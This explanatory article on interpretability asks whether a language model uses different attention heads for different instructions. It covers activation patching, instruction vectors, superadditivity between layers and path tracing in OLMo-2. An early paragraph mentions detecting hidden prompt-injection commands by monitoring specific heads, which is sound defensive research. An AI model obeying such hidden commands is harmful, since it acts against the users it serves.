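# Whether different natural-language instructions recruit different attention heads in a language model

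## Attention heads, circuits and the question about instructions

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. If the prompt is the instruction "Given an adjective, state its antonym." followed by the query "hot", a model that follows instructions well produces "cold". If the instruction is instead "Given an adjective, state its comparative form.", the model should produce "hotter". The query and the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, are the same in both cases, so the difference has to arise while the model processes the prompt.

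Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) used both instructions in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, a study of how models represent instructions. The study belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out, step by step, how a trained network computes its output. Much of this field's work is on attention heads, the hundreds or thousands of small units in a model that copy information from earlier words in a prompt to later ones. Does a model reach "cold" and "hotter" through different heads, the same heads, or the same heads carrying different information?

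If different instructions recruit different heads, removing or monitoring particular heads could target one kind of instruction, such as a command that an attacker has hidden in a document. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a detector that measures how much selected heads attend to the user's own instruction. If all instructions use the same heads, removing those heads would impair the model's ability to follow any of them, and a monitor would have to examine what information the heads carry as well as which ones are active.

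### From the prompt to the answer

A model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, so the full stop at the end of the instruction is a separate token. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then keeps one running vector for each position in the prompt. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's own vector, and each later part of the model adds its output to it. Because the stream is only a running total, whatever one part adds stays in it unless a later part cancels it.

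The parts are arranged in layers, and the smaller of the models that Bigoulaeva and colleagues studied has 16 of them. Each layer has a set of attention heads that work in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which is a small neural network. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) analysed all 672 heads in the model Gemma-2-9B and all 1,600 in Qwen3-14B.

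An MLP block transforms the vector at a single position, and only heads move information between positions. In the example, the vector at "hot" starts out identical under both instructions, and the word "antonym" appears several tokens earlier. Unless some head copies information about "antonym" forward, nothing at or after "hot" can depend on it, and the model would answer both instructions alike. MLP blocks may well do most of the computation that turns "hot" and the request for an opposite into "cold", but a head has to bring the information about that request forward.

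After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If "cold" scores highest, the model outputs "cold".

The arithmetic of a single head is short. What head *h* in layer *l* carries from a source position *j* to the current position *i* is

$$a^{l,h}_{i,j}\; W^{l,h}_{OV}\; x^{l}_{j}$$

*x* is the residual-stream vector at the source position *j*, and *a* is the share of the head's attention that goes to that position. These shares add up to 1 over all positions. The head's value-output matrix, *W_OV*, determines which features the head picks up from the source vector and in what form it adds them at the destination, position *i*. Summing the expression over every *j* gives the head's whole output at *i*.

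Suppose that at "hot" one head puts 0.9 of its attention on the full stop that ends the instruction and 0.1 on "hot" itself. Earlier heads may already have copied information about "antonym" to the full stop. The head's output is 0.9 times the transformed full-stop vector plus 0.1 times the transformed "hot" vector, so it contains mostly information from the instruction and very little from the query.

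The matrix stays fixed after training, so a new instruction cannot change it, but the attention weights and the source vectors depend on the prompt. A new instruction can therefore change which positions a head attends to, or change the vectors at the positions it already attends to. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends and what it copies are separable operations. They also note that a head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions, which is ample for one head to send "opposite" in one run and "comparative" in the next.

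### Circuits and the tools for testing them

Researchers often represent a model as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge joins two nodes when the output of one can reach the other through the residual stream. A circuit is a small part of this graph thought to produce a particular behaviour. An antonym circuit might contain a head that copies information about "antonym" to the instruction's full stop, another that moves it to "hot", and a few MLP blocks that push the output towards "cold".

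*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes an influential early example, a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small that identifies which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. The circuit did better than a simpler candidate but failed the hardest of the paper's tests. A circuit is therefore a hypothesis, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, define one as a subgraph that "is alleged to" implement a behaviour.

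Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of the model with the value from another run. To test a head on the running example, a researcher runs the comparative prompt, saves the head's output, and substitutes it for the head's output in a run of the antonym prompt. If this makes "hotter" more likely relative to "cold", the head carries something that distinguishes the two instructions. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a similar test with two prompts about the Colosseum's location, one ending with "in the city of" and the other with "in the country of". Swapping values between these runs identifies the parts of the model that select which fact to recall, but not the parts that recognise the Colosseum, since both prompts mention it. Copying values from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't shows which parts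 are enough to restore the answer. Copying in the other direction shows which parts the answer needs.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest method sets it to zero, which for a head means replacing its value-output matrix with zeros. Other methods substitute the head's average output over many prompts, or its output on one different prompt, which is the same operation as patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes all three, along with the objection that zeros and averages push a model into states it would never reach in normal use. The choice of method also changes what the ablation tests. Miller and colleagues point out that an average deletes what varies across the prompts and keeps what is constant. A head with its output averaged over antonym prompts alone would therefore still transmit "opposite" and lose only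 the particular word, such as "hot". If the average covered prompts with both instructions, the head would lose the difference between them. A small effect also does not prove that the model makes no use of a head, because in some circuits backup heads take over when a researcher disables the main one.

Suppose these methods have produced a list of heads for each instruction. Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two lists as the number of heads in both divided by the number in either. If the antonym instruction uses heads A, B, C, D and E, and the comparative instruction uses A, B, C, F and G, they share three of seven heads, so the similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43. Identical lists score 1, and lists with no heads in common score 0. A score can be high simply because each instruction uses most of the model's heads. If a model had ten heads and each instruction used nine, the two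 lists would share at least eight, so the similarity could not fall below 0.8. The measure also ignores what each head sends, so head A counts as shared even if it sends "opposite" under one instruction and "comparative" under the other.

### Four possible answers

There are four answers worth separating, and each predicts something that a researcher can check.

| Answer | Overlap between antonym heads and comparative heads | Effect of intervening on the antonym heads |
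|---|---|---|
| Separate heads for each instruction | Low in every layer | Removing them breaks antonyms and spares comparatives |
| The same heads throughout | High in every layer | Removing them breaks both |
| Shared heads in early layers, different ones later | High early, lower later | Removing early heads breaks both; removing late ones breaks only antonyms |
| The same heads carrying different content | High wherever this happens | Removing them breaks both; patching in their outputs from the comparative run turns "cold" into "hotter" |

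If different kinds of instruction used separate heads, it would be easier to switch off one kind without affecting the others. Antonym and comparative instructions probably share some heads, though, because both concern adjectives. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose output, read as words, names the task. Unrelated tasks often had distinct sets of these heads, but similar tasks had many in common.

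Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, provide some support for the view that different instructions recruit the same heads. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and found that ablating one task's circuit reduced accuracy on another task about as much as ablating that other task's own circuit. However, their circuits include MLP blocks as well as heads, and in the one model where they examined the shared components closely, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP blocks. The results are therefore good evidence that tasks share components, but rather weaker evidence that they share heads.

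The use of the same heads under two instructions cannot fully explain how the model responds to them. Only heads carry information from the instruction to the query, so if every head sent exactly the same information under both instructions, the answers would be the same too. When the answers differ, either the shared heads send different information or the difference travels through a few heads that the overlap count missed or underweighted.

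Bigoulaeva and colleagues favour the view that the answer changes with depth. They argue that early heads build a representation of the instruction in much the same way for every task, and that this representation then acts as a "circuit selector" for the later layers.

Two studies provide evidence that the same head can carry different content under different instructions. Mohapatra and Bassett gave models identical facts about which arrows connect three points, A, B and C, then asked either whether a path leads from A through B to C or whether an arrow runs directly from A to C. When they nudged the same head by the same amount under each instruction, the effect on later parts of the model differed. Yang and colleagues examined the content more directly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found that head 25 of layer 16 produces words like "cities" when the prompt asks for a country's capital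 and words like "companies" when it asks who makes a product, a difference that counting active heads would not detect.

These answers could each hold in different layers of the same model. A model could use the same heads for different instructions in the first few layers, one set of heads with different content in the middle, and separate sets near the end. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports a mixture of this sort. Instruction-following tasks divided the work between heads and neurons in broadly the same way, but used partly different components. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied the heads involved in reusing material from the prompt. Searches on different relations found different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly contained a common core that worked across relations.

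The measured overlap between circuits also depends on the level of detail. Li and Subramani found that circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily when they compared whole heads and MLP blocks, but the overlap was close to zero for nearly every pair of tasks when they compared individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. Two instructions can use the same block but different neurons within it, so their circuits may be shared at one level and separate at another.

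### Two tasks, two wordings, or an instruction against examples

Published comparisons of "different prompts" come in three kinds, and a result about one does not transfer to the others.

The question is about comparing two tasks, which means holding the query fixed and changing what the instruction asks for, as with "hot" under the antonym and comparative instructions.

Two wordings of one task, such as "state its antonym" and "give the word with the opposite meaning", have the same right answer, but a model may succeed more often with one than the other. Yang and colleagues tested prompts that all asked for antonyms of the same words, including five wordings of the instruction, and accuracy differed by as much as a factor of four across the prompts. The choice of heads seems to vary less. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation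 in language models?*, found that short and longer instructions for the same tasks picked out nearly the same top heads. Rewordings are most useful as a control. If two wordings of the antonym instruction differed in their heads as much as the antonym and comparative instructions do, nobody could attribute the second difference to the task.

The remaining comparison is between an instruction and worked examples of the same task, such as "big: small; wet: dry; hot:". The published results appear to conflict. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads for each style of prompt and found that the two top-20 lists shared only seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models they tested and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Yang and colleagues found that the two styles shared 73% of their heads on average. The gap probably comes from how each study selected heads rather than from the choice of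 model, since both included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Davidson and colleagues chose heads by how much their outputs raised the probability of the right answer when patched into an uninformative prompt, whereas Yang and colleagues chose heads whose outputs correspond to words that name the task. Neither figure shows whether instructions that ask for different answers, such as "cold" and "hotter", use different heads, since both compare two ways of asking for the same answer.

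## Choosing the instructions and finding where the model holds them

A model may use different heads for two instructions because the tasks differ, or because of differences in the words of the query, the length of the instruction or the form of the answer. A researcher has to rule out the last three causes when choosing the instructions, because counting heads afterwards will not show which cause was responsible.

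Bigoulaeva and colleagues built two contrastive pairs of instructions. The instructions in each pair apply to the same queries but call for different answers. One pair gives the model an adjective and asks for either its antonym or its comparative. The other gives the model an animal and asks either for its most typical colour or whether it can fly. They generated about 200 samples per task with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and checked them by hand.

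They also took four tasks from BigBench, a public collection of tests for language models. The model must judge whether a sentence correctly interprets a metaphor, decide whether an indirect reply means yes or no, count the objects in a sentence, and pick the sarcastic one of two statements. These tasks can show whether a finding extends beyond simple word tasks, but because each has its own queries, they cannot show that a difference in heads is due to the instruction. If the metaphor and counting tasks used different heads, the metaphors and lists of objects in the queries would explain the difference as well as the instructions would.

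In the contrastive pairs, the instruction comes before the query. A vector inside the model depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the state at the instruction's closing full stop is the same whether the query is "hot" or "tall". That state therefore cannot contain the answer.

### A good match and a poor one

The two adjective instructions match well, since each is a single sentence that begins "Given an adjective, state its" and asks for an adjective. But an adjective usually has one comparative form and may have several antonyms, so a model that answers "cool" to "hot" is marked wrong if the answer must exactly match "cold", even though it followed the instruction. "Hotter" also contains the query, while "cold" does not, so heads that copy the query may matter more for comparatives. Rewording the instructions can't remove this difference because it comes from the tasks themselves.

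The animal instructions are poorly matched. The colour instruction is one sentence, ends at token position 10 and allows many answers. The flying instruction ends at position 19 and has a second sentence, which tells the model to print "yes" or "no". If different heads were active at the two final full stops, the cause could be the difference between colour and flight, but it could equally be the extra sentence, the quotation marks or the restriction to two answers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also compare the colour instruction's full stop with the one after "fly" when they trace paths through the model. This comparison removes most of the difference in length but not the difference in answer format.

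A better partner for "can fly" would be "can swim". The two instructions would match in wording, length and permitted answers, and the researcher would only need animals for which the answers differ, such as salmon and sparrows.

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, matched their prompts more closely. Each prompt contains some content, an instruction and a line fixing the answer format. It has two versions, which differ only in an instruction keyword that occupies the same token positions in both. In one task the content is the word "moonlight" and the keyword is "first" or "last", so the answer is "m" or "t". In another the prompt lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", and the keyword names the field to return. The prompt contains everything the model needs, so gaps in the model's knowledge cannot affect the results.

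This precision limits what the comparison can show, because asking for the glyph and asking for the fruit are the same operation, a lookup, with a different target. Even a perfect match between the heads used for those two prompts would be little evidence about antonyms and comparatives. Choosing the first or last letter is closer to a real change of task. The content also comes before the keyword, so the model's state at "glyph" could already include "sigma". Putting the instruction first prevents this.

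### Checking that the model can do both tasks

A model that cannot form antonyms may have no internal representation of the antonym instruction, or an unusual one. The heads it uses for the two instructions would then differ because it succeeds at one task and fails at the other. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore measured competence in two ways. Exact match accuracy is the share of outputs that equal the expected answer. Instructional accuracy is the share that are the right kind of answer, even if they are wrong. For the adjective and colour tasks, GPT-5-nano judged whether outputs were the right kind of answer, using a definition the researchers wrote for each task.

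Instructional accuracy was above 50% for most models and most tasks, but the test is easy to pass. For antonyms, the judge saw the instruction and the answer but not the query, and decided only whether the answer was an English adjective in its ordinary form. A model that replied "hot" to "hot" would pass. Instructional accuracy can rule out a model that ignores the instruction altogether, but a comparison of heads should use prompts that the model answers correctly under both instructions.

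### Moving an instruction from one run to another

Bigoulaeva and colleagues wanted to know whether a model builds a compact representation of the instruction before it reaches the query. They call this representation an instruction vector. Their test uses activation patching on the residual stream:

1. Run the model on the full prompt, instruction and query, and save the residual-stream vector at the last instruction token in some layer.
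2. Run it on a prompt that contains only a filler token and the query, such as "hot". The model now has no way of knowing which task to do.
3. Repeat that second run, but replace the filler token's vector in the same layer with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the correct answer rises among the model's predictions.

The main measure is the reciprocal rank of the answer token, which is 1 if the answer is the model's top prediction, 0.5 if it is second and 0.1 if it is tenth. The effect of a patch is

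$$\frac{1}{\text{rank after patching}} - \frac{1}{\text{rank before patching}}$$

averaged over the prompts. An average gain of 0.16 could mean that the answer went from nowhere to first place on 16 prompts in 100, or that it climbed to about sixth place on all of them. Gains far down the list hardly register: a move from 1,000th place to 500th adds only 0.001.

They ran this test on the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models. For each size they compared the base model, trained only to predict text, with two versions trained further. One was given supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example responses, and the other direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferences between responses. Layers are numbered 0 to 15 in the smaller models and 0 to 31 in the larger ones. The table gives the largest gain from patching one or two layers,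 with the layers in brackets. Where several combinations tied, it shows one.

| Task | 1B base | 1B DPO | 7B base | 7B DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.16 (1 and 14) | 0.13 (3 and 14) | 0.10 (7 and 18) | 0.10 (8 and 26) |
| Comparative | 0.08 (1) | 0.07 (0) | 0.11 (3 and 18) | 0.12 (6 and 9) |
| Colour | 0.15 (6 and 13) | 0.12 (5 and 13) | 0.01 (9 and 12) | 0.02 (8 and 14) |
| Can fly | 0.17 (4 and 8) | 0.04 (3 and 7) | 0.06 (0 and 11) | 0.04 (0 and 13) |

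The state at the last instruction token carries usable information about the task, since one or two vectors from that position improve the answer's rank in a prompt with no instruction. The best combinations usually include a vector from a layer in the first third of the model, often paired with one from a much later layer.

But the gains were small. No pair of layers raised the average by more than 0.17, and the best set of three layers reached 0.22. For colour in the 7B models, the patch barely helped. On BigBench, the gain for implied yes-or-no replies was zero in the 1B models and at most 0.01 in the 7B ones, and object counting also stayed at zero in the 1B models. Probably either most of what the model needs for these tasks is spread over several tokens, or the model does not do the task well enough for the patch to help.

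Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble with counting in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. They patched vectors from prompts containing worked examples into prompts without any. This worked for 12 of their 14 simple tasks but failed for counting colours and counting fruit in a short list, where the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave.

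The choice of measure also affects which layers look important. In the 1B SFT model, the best pair of layers for the flying task is 3 and 7 when measured by reciprocal rank, but 0 and 11 when measured by the answer's logit. Bigoulaeva and colleagues rely mainly on rank because a vector with large values can raise the logits of all tokens.

A more serious gap in the test is that it tracks the correct answer but not the answer to the contrasting instruction. A patched vector that conveyed only "an adjective comes next" would raise both "cold" and "hotter". One that conveyed only "answer yes or no" would lift the right answer for the flying task into the top two without conveying anything about flight. The gains therefore show that the vector carries useful information from the instruction, but that information may not identify the task.

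Pola and Balasubramanian's test closes this gap, because they count a success only when the patch switches the answer to the one that the other instruction requires. In three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, patching the keyword's vectors often flipped the answer in early layers but almost never did past a certain depth. The early successes are close to guaranteed, since replacing a word's vector at the start amounts to replacing the word. The later drop is more informative, because it shows that the relevant information from the keyword has already moved to other positions by that depth, so changing the keyword's vectors no longer makes a difference. Patching content tokens that were identical in both prompts never flipped an answer, so patching does not by itself disturb the model enough to change its output.

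*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two further controls that would suit the adjective pair. One patches in values from a prompt with the same rule but different words, to check that the effect comes from the rule. The other patches random heads outside the circuit, to check that it depends on the particular heads.

Other researchers locate instructions by subtracting activations. *Weight Patching* takes the residual-stream vector at a chosen token with the instruction present, subtracts the vector from a matched prompt without it, and averages the differences over many prompts. It then uses the layer whose average difference best restores the behaviour as the reference point. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) reports that vectors computed in instruction-tuned models also improve base models, so a base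 model can evidently use at least some of this information when given it. This fits the table, where the 1B base model gains at least as much as the DPO version on every task.

### Two layers together

Bigoulaeva and colleagues noticed that patching two layers at once often did more than the two separate patches would suggest. They call this superadditivity and write it as

$$f(x_i \cup x_j) \ge f(x_i) + f(x_j)$$

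Here *x_i* and *x_j* are the instruction vectors in layers *i* and *j*, and *f* is the effect of patching them.

The clearest example is the flying task in the 1B base model. Patching layers 4 and 8 together raised the average reciprocal rank by 0.17. No single layer raised it by more than 0.05, so the two separate effects add up to at most 0.10, which is at least 0.07 less than the combined effect.

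The inequality fails in other cases. For colour in the same model, layer 6 alone gave 0.11 and layer 7 alone gave 0.10, but together they gave 0.14, well below their sum of 0.21. For antonyms in the 1B DPO model, layers 0 and 3 gave 0.10 and 0.11 separately but only 0.07 together. For comparatives in the 1B models, no pair of layers did better than the best single layer.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that the inequality holds with near-zero p-values, but their significance test can't support this. For each leading combination of layers, they marked the inequality true (1) or false (0) on each prompt and ran a t-test on the marks. The t-values they report are what results from comparing the average mark, which must lie between 0 and 1, with the number 50. Suppose the inequality holds on 99 prompts out of 100. The average is 0.99 and its standard error is 0.01, so

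$$t = \frac{0.99 - 50}{0.01} = -4901$$

That value and −4,999 each appear several times in their results. A value of −4,999 corresponds to the inequality holding on one prompt in 100, and its p-value is also close to zero. Almost any data would have been significant under this test. They probably meant to compare the average with 50%.

The t-values can be used to calculate how often the inequality held. In the 1B base model, it held on 57 of 100 prompts for layers 4 and 8 on the flying task, 88 for layers 5 and 8 on the same task, and 44 for layers 6 and 7 on the colour task. These counts can overstate superadditivity because the inequality allows equality, so a pair passes even if its second layer adds nothing. Adding the final layer to any other layer, for example, generally left the average gain unchanged. Superadditivity occurs for some pairs of layers, but it isn't a general property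 of instruction vectors.

### Why single scores mislead

Even occasional superadditivity is a problem for any method that scores components one at a time. If layer 4 matters mainly when layer 8 also carries the instruction, testing layer 4 alone will underestimate its importance. A researcher who ranks heads by their separate effects and keeps the top 20 could discard heads that matter a good deal in combination.

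Other work, some of it older, provides better evidence for this. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) examined where models store facts and found that patching several neighbouring MLP layers together typically gave a peak effect at least 20% larger than the sum of the single-layer effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a larger gap for heads. In GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying the recipient in a sentence, removing 11 main and backup heads together reduced the model's preference for the right name by 1.30, while the reductions from removing each head separately added up to 0.67. For a random set of 11 heads, the joint effect and the sum were about equal.

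Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why a single patching score can mislead. The score combines a component's own effect with an interaction effect, which depends on the state of the rest of the model. Because of this interaction, one head in that same GPT-2 circuit looks essential in one test and minor in another. Copying the head's normal output into a run on an altered prompt raised the preference for the right name by 2.58, but replacing its output in a normal run lowered the preference by only 0.29.

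They also prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_B \rVert \times \text{maximum curvature}$$

The first term is how much the change of prompt moves the component's output, and the second is how much it moves everything that bypasses the component. The curvature measures how nonlinear the later computation is. Closely matched prompts therefore tend to keep interactions small. When two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two directions of patching gave almost identical rankings of GPT-2 small's heads, with a correlation of 0.996. The correlation was 0.10 for a number-comparison task in GPT-2 XL, where the prompts differed more.

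This is another reason to prefer tight contrastive pairs. Bigoulaeva and colleagues' patching test compares a full instruction with no instruction, which is a large change, so we should expect interactions between layers. Patching between the antonym and comparative prompts would be a smaller change and might well show less superadditivity.

Superadditivity also has ordinary explanations. One is that reciprocal rank can be superadditive even when the layers' effects on the answer's logit are additive. Suppose that each of two layers adds 2 to the logit and that together they add 4. If a gain of 2 lifts the answer from 100th place to tenth and a gain of 4 lifts it to first, the reciprocal rank rises by 0.09 for each layer alone and by 0.99 for the pair.

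Another explanation is that later tokens collect information from the instruction at several depths. A patch in layer 8 cannot affect the heads before it, and a patch in layer 4 lacks any information the full stop would have gathered from the instruction in layers 5 to 8. Patching both layers supplies information to the heads before layer 8 and to those after it. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models that process images read bar charts, treats a larger effect from several layers as accumulated recovery, not as evidence that every layer performs the same operation. Superadditivity also doesn't show that antonyms and comparatives use different heads, because it concerns how the effects of patching two layers combine under one instruction.

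### Two hundred ways to give the same instruction

An instruction vector might reflect the exact wording of an instruction rather than the task. To test this, Bigoulaeva and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rephrase each instruction in 200 ways, varying its syntax, style and complexity, and checked the rephrasings by hand. They then recorded the residual-stream vector at the last token of each version in every layer.

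The vectors clustered by task, though some clusters, including those for antonyms and comparatives, overlapped in a two-dimensional projection. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that divides the full space with flat boundaries, on some of the vectors and tested it on others. It identified the task with more than 98% accuracy for every cluster in both base and post-trained models, so post-training doesn't create the separation.

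The probe may succeed partly because of the instructions' vocabulary. Most ways of asking for an antonym contain "antonym" or "opposite", and a trace of either word at the final full stop would be enough to identify the task. Li and colleagues considered the same problem in their decoding experiment and found that accuracy remained high for a subset of tasks with shared vocabulary.

They also found that a probe can detect task information that doesn't restore the task. In Gemma 3 models given worked examples, a probe could identify the task almost perfectly from every formatting token they tested, including the "Q" that opens each question. But for most tasks, patching a vector into a new prompt restored the task only when the vector came from the colon just before the answer. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that models represent written instructions "eagerly", before the query arrives, while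 Li and colleagues describe a representation that forms "just in time". The two findings are compatible because an explicit instruction is complete at its full stop, while a list of examples has no such end point. The 98% figure doesn't show when the model starts to use the information. Only the patching results bear on that, and their effects are modest.

Separable vectors do not imply separate heads either. One head can send different content under each instruction, and a probe could tell the resulting vectors apart just as well as if two heads had produced them. Finding out which heads are involved requires following the information from the full stop to the answer. The 200 paraphrases would be useful there too, for checking how much head activity varies with wording alone, but Bigoulaeva and colleagues did not use them for this.

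## Tracing the paths from an instruction to the answer

Bigoulaeva and colleagues follow the information from the full stop to the answer without changing anything inside the model. They run the model once on a prompt, record its internal values, and rewrite the run as a sum of paths, each leading from one input token to the output. They then keep the paths that favour the correct answer and note which heads those paths pass through. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) describes an earlier method that traces a prediction back through the network and also scores connections without patching them.

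### Turning one run into a sum of paths

Splitting a run into paths only works if every step is linear, meaning that it multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. Applying a linear step to a sum of vectors gives the same result as applying it to each vector and adding the results, so the output splits into one contribution from each vector. An attention head is linear once its attention weights are fixed. The MLP block is not linear, and neither is normalisation, which rescales a vector according to its size.

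The first step is therefore to freeze these two operations at the values they took in the recorded run. An MLP block multiplies its input by a matrix *W*₁, applies an activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix *W*₂. The simplest activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If *W*₁ produces (3, −2), ReLU returns (3, 0). Multiplying by a diagonal matrix *D* with 1 and 0 on its diagonal gives the same result, so for this input the whole block equals

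$$V = W_2\, D\, W_1$$

Normalisation becomes a fixed map *U* in the same way, because its scaling factor stays at its value from the recorded run.

This substitution is very accurate for the input it comes from. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) froze the activation functions, normalisation and attention weights of several model families, including OLMo-2. In the models he plotted, the resulting linear system reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million at standard numerical precision.

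The second step is to write each layer in terms of the frozen maps. Bigoulaeva and colleagues' equation for the vector at position *i* after layer *l* is

$$X_i^{l+1} = U_i^{l,\text{mlp}}(I+V_i^l)\,U_i^{l,\text{att}}X_i^l \;+\; U_i^{l,\text{mlp}}(I+V_i^l)\,U_i^{l,\text{att}}\sum_h\sum_j a_{i,j}^{l,h}\,W_{OV}^{l,h}X_j^l$$

The first term is what was already in the residual stream at position *i*. The second is what the heads bring from each position *j*, where *a* is the attention weight and *W_OV* is the head's value-output matrix, as before. *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so *I* + *V* means that each vector both skips the MLP block and passes through it. With *H* heads, a vector can reach position *i* in *H* + 1 ways (through any head, or by staying in the residual stream) and can then take either path at the MLP block, which gives 2(*H* + 1) routes through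 each layer.

OLMo-2 differs slightly from this equation. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which documents the models, they normalise the output of the attention heads and of the MLP block before adding it to the stream, and do not normalise the stream itself. They also use a smoother activation function called SwiGLU, so *D* would contain a range of values and not just ones and zeros. For OLMo-2 the frozen layer should read

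$$X_i^{l+1} = (I + U_i^{l,\text{mlp}}V_i^l)\Big(X_i^l + U_i^{l,\text{att}}\sum_h\sum_j a_{i,j}^{l,h}\,W_{OV}^{l,h}X_j^l\Big)$$

The number of routes is the same and the argument goes through.

The third step cuts down the number of paths. A model with 16 layers and 16 heads in each has 34 routes through every layer, which makes about 3 × 10²⁴ combinations before anyone considers that each head draws on many positions. Bigoulaeva and colleagues follow a head only to the token it attends to most:

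$$j = \arg\max a_i^{l,h}$$

In some experiments they follow the two or three most-attended tokens instead. This number is the attention width, *k*.

The fourth step is to multiply the frozen maps along a path into a single matrix *P*. Applying *P* to the starting token's embedding, the vector the model assigns to that token before the first layer, and converting the result into vocabulary scores gives the path's own contribution to every possible answer:

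$$W_U\, P\, W_E\, T_i$$

The matrix *W_E* turns token *T_i* into its embedding, and *W_U* turns the final vector into logits. The last step is to rank all tokens by these logits and keep the path if the correct answer is in the top 100.

### A worked illustration

The example here is an invented model with two layers of two heads each, a residual stream of two numbers, and no MLP blocks or normalisation. The prompt has three tokens, "antonym", "." and "hot", and the correct answer is "cold". The output vocabulary has four words, and a vector (*x*, *y*) gives "cold" a score of *x*, "hotter" *y*, "warm" −*x* and "wet" −*y*. Because there are so few words, the rule is to keep a path if "cold" is in the top two.

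The full stop's vector starts as (1, 2). In layer 1, head A at "hot" puts 0.6 of its attention on the full stop, more than on any other token. The head's matrix doubles the first number and halves the second, so the head delivers 0.6 × (2, 1) = (1.2, 0.6). Layer 2 leaves this vector unchanged. "Cold" ranks first with a score of 1.2, so this path is kept.

In a second path, the full stop's vector stays where it is during layer 1. In layer 2, head C at "hot" puts 0.8 of its attention on the full stop. The head's matrix turns (1, 2) into (−0.5, 2), so with a weight of 0.8 it delivers (−0.4, 1.6). "Hotter" now ranks first with 1.6, "warm" second with 0.4, and "cold" third with −0.4, so the path is dropped.

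Head B in layer 1 puts 0.7 of its attention on "antonym" and 0.2 on the full stop. With *k* = 2, the method would trace the path through the full stop and rank it like the others, but with *k* = 1 it never calculates what the head carries from there, even if that would be useful.

### Which tokens the paths start from

Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced paths only in the 1B models, because of memory limits. They averaged the number of high-ranking paths over 100 prompts per task and found at most on the order of 1,000 per token.

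The last instruction token generally produced the most high-ranking paths. If these paths were scattered at random, the count should instead fall steadily from the first token to the last, because a token near the start of the prompt has more later positions for its paths to pass through.

The flying task, which has a two-sentence instruction, was the exception. The most high-ranking paths started at the first full stop, at position 11, not the final one. Bigoulaeva and colleagues point out that the first sentence is already a complete instruction, and they take the result as further evidence that models represent instructions eagerly.

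The peak is suggestive, but it may only reflect how many heads attend to full stops. A token that many heads attend to will start more paths of every kind, useful or not. If heads tend to attend to punctuation that closes a sentence, full stops would start more high-ranking paths even if each path were no more likely to rank highly than one from another token. The share of each token's traced paths that rank highly would be a better measure than the number.

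The claim of sparsity also depends on the total number of paths traced. Bigoulaeva and colleagues compare the thousand or so high-ranking paths with the combinatorial number of possible paths, most of which were never traced. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random ordering puts the right answer in the top 100 one time in a thousand. A thousand high-ranking paths would therefore be about what chance predicts if a million paths were traced, but far more than chance predicts if only 5,000 were. A simple control would be to count the paths in the antonym run that put "hotter", or some unrelated adjective, in the top 100.

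A path from the full stop begins with the full stop's embedding, which is identical under the antonym and comparative instructions. If an early head copies information about "antonym" to the full stop and a later head carries it on, that path counts toward "antonym", where it started, not the full stop. Paths that start at the full stop can differ between the two instructions only through the frozen quantities: the attention weights, the activation values and the scaling factors. So the count at the full stop does not directly measure how much the model uses the instruction stored there.

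The results at wider attention fit this reading. For comparatives, the full stop still tended to produce the largest share of high-ranking paths. For antonyms with *k* above 1, the token just before the full stop produced a larger share in every model tested. Bigoulaeva and colleagues suggest that the antonym task is more open-ended, so the model has more possible answers to sort through. But the token before the full stop is the end of the word "antonym", an obvious place for paths to "cold" to start. In the comparative instruction, the token before the full stop is "form". The word "comparative" seems to fall at position 6, and these wider traces covered only positions 7 to 16, so the equivalent token was probably never counted.

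### What the attention rule leaves out

Following only the strongest link discards a lot. Suppose a head gives 0.35 of its attention to a comma and 0.33 to the full stop. The trace at *k* = 1 follows the comma and drops the full stop, although the two weights are almost equal. If the vector at the full stop is much larger than the one at the comma, the discarded link carried more. Attention patterns can also mislead about a head's causal role in other ways.

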